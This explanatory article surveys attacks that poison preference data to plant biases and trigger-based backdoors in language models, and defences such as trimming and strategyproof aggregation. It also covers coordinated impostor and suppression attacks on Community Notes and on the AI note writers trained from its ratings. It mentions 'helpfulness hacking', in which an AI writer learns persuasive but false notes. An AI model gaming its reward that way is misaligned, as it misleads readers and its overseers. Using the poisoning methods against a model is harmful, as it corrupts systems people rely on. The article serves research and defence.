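### Earlier attackers could write the answers

Researchers had poisoned preference data before, but they assumed more powerful attackers. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who adds pairs of answers to a public dataset that developers then download. The attacker wants a model to mention a particular company or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, positively or negatively. The researchers had another language model write such answers and labelled them as preferred. One of their two datasets came from Reddit, where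 users' upvotes and downvotes determined which of two replies counted as better.

Adding 3,500 such pairs to the 349,000 from Reddit, or 2,000 to a dataset of 44,000, was enough to corrupt the reward model. With the smaller dataset, the reward model ranked the attacker's answers above the originally preferred ones 95% of the time for positive mentions and 80% for negative ones. In most experiments, one round of training against the corrupted reward model at least doubled how often the language model produced the mentions the attacker wanted.

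*POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 models. The attacker edited the preferred answers in 3% of a dataset to include a name such as Tesla or Trump, and added a short trigger sentence to the prompts. After DPO training, the trigger increased how often models mentioned the names by an average of 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9b and 82 points for Qwen-1.5-14b. Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the increase was 8 points for the smallest model, 78 for the 14-billion-parameter model and 54 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

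These figures show that DPO itself gives little protection. *SAFER* (2025) also cites a study in which poisoning 0.5% of the pairs was enough to plant a harmful backdoor through DPO. The weak effect of votes under DPO may therefore be due as much to the attacker's limited control over the answers as to the method.

Fu and colleagues also found that the attack's effect grew log-linearly with the share of poisoned data. Because the attacker altered part of an existing dataset, the number of poisoned pairs rose with their share, and the experiment could not separate the two effects. The result therefore does not contradict Souly and colleagues.

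### What the defences cost

An operator could try to find the poisoned examples and delete them. Baumgärtner and colleagues found this ineffective because their poisoned answers closely resembled the normal ones. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) reports that, for reward models that judge generated images, reward-based detectors set to flag 5% of clean pairs by mistake caught at most 8.6% of the poisoned ones. At those rates, a dataset with 100 poisoned and 9,900 clean pairs would lose about nine poisoned pairs and 495 clean ones. A detector this weak would do more harm than good, though votes on text may be easier or harder to screen.

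The vote attack leaves one obvious trace, because the attacker has to put the invented fact into the prompt. An operator could ignore votes on answers that mostly repeat the prompt, although Hillel and colleagues did not test this. The model would then learn less from people who ask it to correct or shorten their own text, since those answers also repeat the prompt. A limit on votes per account, or the user-level filtering that Ju and colleagues tested for BlenderBot 3, would force the attacker to spread 100 votes over many accounts.

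*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes a defence that doesn't require identifying the attacker's data. The attacker can swap the preferred and rejected answers in up to K of N pairs. In the simplified kind of model the paper analyses, each swap shifts the training gradient by a fixed amount that depends on how much the two answers differ. The operator can calculate this amount for every pair in advance and remove the K pairs with the largest values. A softer version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight.

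They prove that the gradient then differs from the one for clean, complete data by at most

(S + Kδ)/N + Kδ/(N − K)

where S is the sum of the K removed values and δ is the largest value that remains. The first term is the cost of losing clean data, and the second is the damage that the remaining swaps can do. Without any trimming, K swaps could shift the gradient by at most S/N, which is less than the first term alone. The formula therefore does not prove that trimming helps. It describes a worst case, and the real cost is lower if the removed pairs resemble the rest.

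The evidence for trimming comes from experiments instead. Yang and colleagues used 160,000 pairs from the Reddit dataset, swapped 30% of them and measured how far the resulting model's choices were from those of a model trained on clean data. When the attacker swapped the most influential pairs, trimming reduced this distance from 0.155 to 0.018, and the softer version reduced it to 0.064. But trimming is designed to remove those pairs. Against an attack aimed at a chosen target model, they also added a penalty for moving far from the starting model. The distance was 0.130 with the penalty alone, and trimming reduced it by a further 9%.

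Both versions, combined with the penalty, beat ordinary DPO when the attacker swapped 20–30% of the pairs, though the researchers call 30% a severe stress test. With fewer swaps, the loss of clean data and the effect of the penalty could outweigh the protection. An attack with 100 false votes among 10,000 is well below 20%, at only 1% of the votes. The operator must also guess K. A guess that is too low voids the guarantee, and one that is too high discards more honest feedback. The method also assumes that the attacker swaps labels on existing pairs, while an attacker who votes adds new examples.

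*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) trains two reward models that filter each other's data. With 40% of the labels wrong, this improved the score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by up to 9.94 points. Those labels were noisy rather than deliberately false. If an attacker's votes all support the same claim, both models may learn it and fail to filter out those votes.

**Doing without votes.** Developers can also train on rewards from a program that checks, for example, whether a mathematical answer is right or code passes its tests. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that this leaves no outside preference labels to poison. But such a program, like GitHub's automated grader, misses whatever its designers did not think to test. It cannot detect that an explanation confused people, and tests of whether code works would not catch a missing certificate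 check.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) treat dishonest feedback as a problem of voting rules. They call a training method strategyproof if no rater can get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences. They prove that existing methods are not strategyproof, and that in the worst case a single dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the raters on average.

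If a method is strategyproof, meaning no rater can gain by misreporting their preferences, then with k raters it can achieve at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction in the worst case, or a tenth with ten raters. The proof builds on a classic theorem about elections, which shows that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. Under either kind of rule, the outcome can go against what nearly everyone wants.

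Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a compromise. Their method estimates each rater's preferences separately, as weights on features of the answers, and takes the median of each weight across raters. If four raters give a feature weights of 1, 2, 2 and 3 and an attacker reports 100, the mean is 21.6 but the median is still 2. The method then allows for errors in the estimates by choosing the model that does best under cautious assumptions. Under further conditions, raters gain little by lying, and the result approaches the best possible one as the amount of data grows.

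The method needs a lot of data from each person, though. One part of the bound on its error is proportional to

k √(d/n)

where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons that each rater makes. To keep this term constant when the number of raters doubles, each of them has to make four times as many comparisons. This may be feasible with a small paid panel, but most chatbot users vote rarely. A median also gives way once one party controls more than half of the raters, so the operator still has to limit fake accounts.

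## Community Notes: requiring agreement between raters who usually disagree

Community Notes, which the social network X uses to add context to misleading posts, shows a note only when people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This differs from a median, which lets a majority of raters decide. Twitter, now X, began the programme in January 2021 as a pilot named Birdwatch and extended it worldwide in December 2022. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced similar systems.

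X relies on volunteers to judge claims because it wants to avoid central editorial control and because the claims are new each day. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, tracked 27 false claims about the US midterm elections of November 2026. Fourteen of them first appeared as posts on X, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026). *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, an account of running an automated note writer, explains that election rumours reuse familiar plots, such as dead voters and destroyed ballots. But each rumour involves a new place and incident that somebody has to investigate.

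### How a note gets onto a post

*From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026) explains that contributors need a verified phone number, a clean record and at least six months of activity on X. An earlier version of the study, *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), reports that newcomers start by rating existing notes. They gain "rating impact" when their rating matches the note's eventual status and lose it otherwise. This rewards good judgement, but also guessing what other people will say.

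A note is usually one or two sentences with links to sources. Contributors choose which notes to rate, and rate each as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A note stays at "Needs More Ratings" until it becomes "Helpful", in which case X shows it to everyone under the post, or "Not Helpful". In practice it needs about ten ratings to become Helpful and five to become Not Helpful, X's team reports in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). A new rater's judgements may count only after ten ratings, according to *Contributor helpfulness scores*, a page of X's Community Notes documentation.

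### The scoring formula

X publishes its code and, after 48 hours, its ratings. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, set out the core formula, a form of the matrix factorisation that shops use:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

A rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. μ is the general mean, i_u is the rater's leniency, and i_n is the note's helpfulness. f_u and f_n are the rater's and the note's positions on a viewpoint scale. The algorithm learns this scale from who agrees with whom, and nobody defines it in advance. The product f_u · f_n is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side of the scale.

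A shop wants to know how well a product matches a customer's taste. X estimates the match between rater and note in order to set it aside, because only i_n counts as the note's score. Training finds the values that minimise

Σ [(r − predicted rating)² + 0.15(i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + 0.03(f_u² + f_n²)]

where r is the actual rating and the sum covers all ratings. The penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoint. If viewpoint can explain why people like a note, the algorithm therefore gives the note little credit for helpfulness.

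X shows a note if i_n is above 0.40. According to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which used the June 2025 code, f_n must also lie between −0.5 and 0.5. This excludes strongly one-sided notes.

In a hypothetical example, 90 raters are at +0.5 on the viewpoint scale and 10 are at −0.5. None is unusually lenient or strict, and the general mean is 0.17. Everyone in the larger group rates Note A helpful, and everyone in the smaller group rates it not helpful. In each group, 80% rate Note B helpful and the rest rate it not helpful.

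| Note | Plain average | Helpfulness (i_n) | Viewpoint (f_n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, loved by one group | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.91 |
| B, liked by most of both | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| A, after 900 more helpful ratings from the larger group | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.87 |

X would show Note B and not Note A, although Note A has the higher average. Another 900 supporters would barely change Note A's score. Even if nobody from the smaller group had rated Note A, its score would reach only 0.35. A one-sided campaign to promote a note therefore achieves little, however many people join it.

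### Imitating the other side, or refusing to agree

The formula's only information about raters is their past ratings, so someone can build a history that makes an account look like a member of the other group. Raters can also block a note that they would rate as helpful if they were honest. The table continues the example.

| Change | Helpfulness (i_n) | Viewpoint (f_n) |
|---|---|---|
| A gets 13 helpful ratings from accounts that imitate the smaller group | 0.52 | 0.49 |
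| The smaller group rates B not helpful | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| The smaller group does not rate B | 0.26 | 0.66 |

Thirteen impostors can get the note published, which 900 genuine supporters could not do. Blocking a note is even easier, because any group whose agreement is necessary can veto it. In this example, withholding ratings works almost as well as rating the note down, and it leaves no false ratings for X to detect.

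Selvam and colleagues tested imitation on data from January 2025, with 1.85 million notes and 126.9 million ratings. They simulated 100 accounts that each rated 100 notes to try to reach an assigned point on the viewpoint scale. The accounts ended up spread from about −0.4 to 0.4, which covers much of the range of real users. The researchers then estimated that up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores would need fewer than ten extra ratings each to rise above the threshold. In some cases even a not-helpful rating raised the score, which is possible because each rating also shifts the estimate of the note's viewpoint.

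These figures describe only the core formula. X also searches for groups of accounts that rate notes alike, and it delays showing some notes to gather more ratings. Four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes, and according to the paper, X has deployed countermeasures.

Truong and colleagues studied suppression instead. A note's true helpfulness is unknown in real data, so they generated 20,000 notes with known helpfulness and viewpoint, along with 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings. They matched the mix of ratings and the number of ratings per note and per rater to X's data, ran X's published code, and compared its decisions with the correct ones.

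In a small preliminary test in which every rater rated every note, the algorithm withheld only 1.3% of the helpful notes. With realistically sparse ratings, it withheld more than 40% in every condition compared, even though all raters were honest. (The share reported as the baseline for the manipulation tests is 30–40%.) When raters differed widely in leniency, it withheld more than 80%. The algorithm wrongly showed unhelpful notes less often, rarely more than 20% of them.

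They then added raters who marked down notes they recognised as helpful:

- **Without coordination:** when about 12% of raters did this consistently, X's code showed none of the helpful notes, and every note it did show was unhelpful.
- **With a shared target:** when about 20% of raters marked down only helpful notes with one viewpoint, the code suppressed all of those notes and treated the others as before. If raters were polarised or mostly rated one side's notes, as few as 5% could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

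To exclude bad raters, X discards the ratings of anyone whose ratings match the final status of notes less than two-thirds of the time. This filter removed most of the bad raters while they were few, but once they made up more than about 12% of raters, they changed the final statuses, so the filter no longer detected them. BlenderBot's user-level filters have the same weakness when trolls are in the majority, but X's filter failed with a much smaller share of bad raters.

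The percentages are shares of all raters. In X's data, 12% of the 1.15 million raters would be about 138,000 people, more than most campaigns could recruit. But a single note needs only about ten ratings, so a much smaller group could affect the notes it cares about. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a probable case. A note on a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy became Helpful about three hours after the claim appeared. The account that posted the claim then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as not helpful, and the note lost its Helpful status after about a day. The timing suggests that the appeal worked, though honest raters could also have changed the result.

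### Notes that never appear

Requiring agreement keeps most notes off the site. In the data that Selvam and colleagues used, 7.9% of notes were Helpful, 4.0% were Not Helpful and 88.1% still needed more ratings. ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) reports a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a Helpful note, though most views come in the first few hours. During Hurricanes Helene and Milton, only 10% of the widely shared false claims in ISD's sample got a visible note, and those notes took 46 hours on average to appear. NewsGuard examined 189 posts with false midterm claims in October 2026 and found notes on 13.

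Disagreement is only part of the reason. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026, 54% of the notes that still needed ratings had fewer than ten, so most of these notes had not yet had a real chance of being shown. More raters would help them, but not the notes on which the two sides remain divided. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) analyses all 1.9 million notes that had received ratings by March 2025 and attributes the shortage of notes on polarising content to the design itself. Unlike a shop's defences, which mainly disadvantage new products, this one most disadvantages notes on divisive subjects, where false claims may matter most.

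The delay makes notes much less useful. Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026) reports on a study of 237,180 posts that received notes, along with their reposts. The study found that notes generally reduced a post's spread but often arrived after its most viral stage.

### AI writers trained on the ratings

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models write notes, to produce more of them faster, while only people rate them. The ratings would also train the models, which the paper calls reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different kinds of raters would judge a draft, and the helpfulness score i_n calculated from these predicted ratings would be the reward. A draft that pleased one side and annoyed the other would therefore receive a low reward, whereas under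 a simple thumbs-up reward it could do well if the side it pleased were larger.

A false statement that both sides find plausible would still earn a high reward. In what Li and colleagues call "helpfulness hacking", the model could learn to write persuasive notes that seem neutral but are wrong. They also expect a model that maximises the score to write bland, uniform notes, and they warn that too many AI notes could overwhelm the raters. They suggest giving some reward for new approaches, and having AI systems argue for and against a note to help raters check it.

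X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. Anyone can apply to run one, but it must first pass automatic checks on 50 trial notes. For example, at least 95% of the notes must have working links. After that, its daily quota depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (Helpful notes − Not Helpful notes) / all its notes

A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500.

The largest note writer is X's own Community Writer, which uses two versions of the language model Grok. X trained one of them further on what raters had found helpful. Miller and colleagues do not specify the reward used in this training, so it is unclear how closely it follows the 2025 proposal. Other models choose which posts deserve a note, reject weak drafts and delete notes that get poor early ratings.

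In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of Helpful ones, but received 22% of all ratings. That share is low partly because deleted notes collect no more ratings. The daily number of Helpful notes from all writers rose by 86% in the year after the first AI writer started. X's own team made this before-and-after comparison, and other changes may have contributed to the rise. People still covered subjects that the models did not, and 30% of posts with a Helpful note had no AI note.

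In an outside test, Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X. Of its notes, 13.07% became Helpful, compared with 18.02% of human notes. But AI writers could submit notes only later than human writers, so their notes collected fewer ratings, which the algorithm penalises. The AI writer still had a higher success rate than 84.7% of individual human writers.

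### What a false rating can do once it is also a reward

When people wrote all the notes, a false rating mainly affected the note being rated. Now it can also affect future notes, which gives manipulators more reason to submit false ratings. Miller and colleagues don't report testing such an attack, but their description of the system shows where false ratings could enter it.

Suppose 15 of an AI writer's last 100 notes are rated Helpful and four are rated Not Helpful. Its hit rate is 11% (15 minus four, out of 100), and X's formula gives it a daily quota of 80 notes. If a campaign gets three of the Helpful notes rated Not Helpful instead, the hit rate falls to 5% and the quota to 15. The campaign thereby blocks up to 65 notes a day, on any subject.

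The Community Writer checks its notes' ratings every minute and can delete a note after three or four ratings if its model predicts with high confidence that the note will fail. A few hostile early ratings could therefore get a note deleted before it receives the ten it needs. The model takes raters' viewpoints into account, which makes a one-sided attack harder but would not stop accounts that imitate both sides. The Community Writer also gives one of its filters the 100 most recent notes that raters rejected or that it deleted, so that the filter can reject similar drafts.

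The model that selects posts learns from which posts received Helpful notes, and its inputs include the outcomes of earlier notes on the same author. If an author's followers regularly block notes, the model may learn that notes on that author are unlikely to be rated Helpful. Honest disagreement among raters would have the same effect for any divisive subject.

A manipulator can also supply text, unlike the voters in Hillel and colleagues' chatbot attack. A Community Notes contributor can write a note and have other accounts rate it, which adds an example of what people supposedly find helpful. Users who request a note can also suggest sources, and the trained version of Grok receives the most popular suggestions. Social Media Today's *X Tests Collaborative AI-Powered Community Notes* describes another channel, in which AI drafts a note on request and contributors improve it through ratings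 and suggestions.

X could train only on notes whose status has stayed the same for several weeks. This would give X time to find fake accounts, but the AI writers would be slower to learn how to handle new kinds of claims. It would not help against people who withhold ratings, because the notes they block never become Helpful. Human raters can still stop X from showing a bad AI note, but they cannot rate a note that the AI writers have learned not to write.
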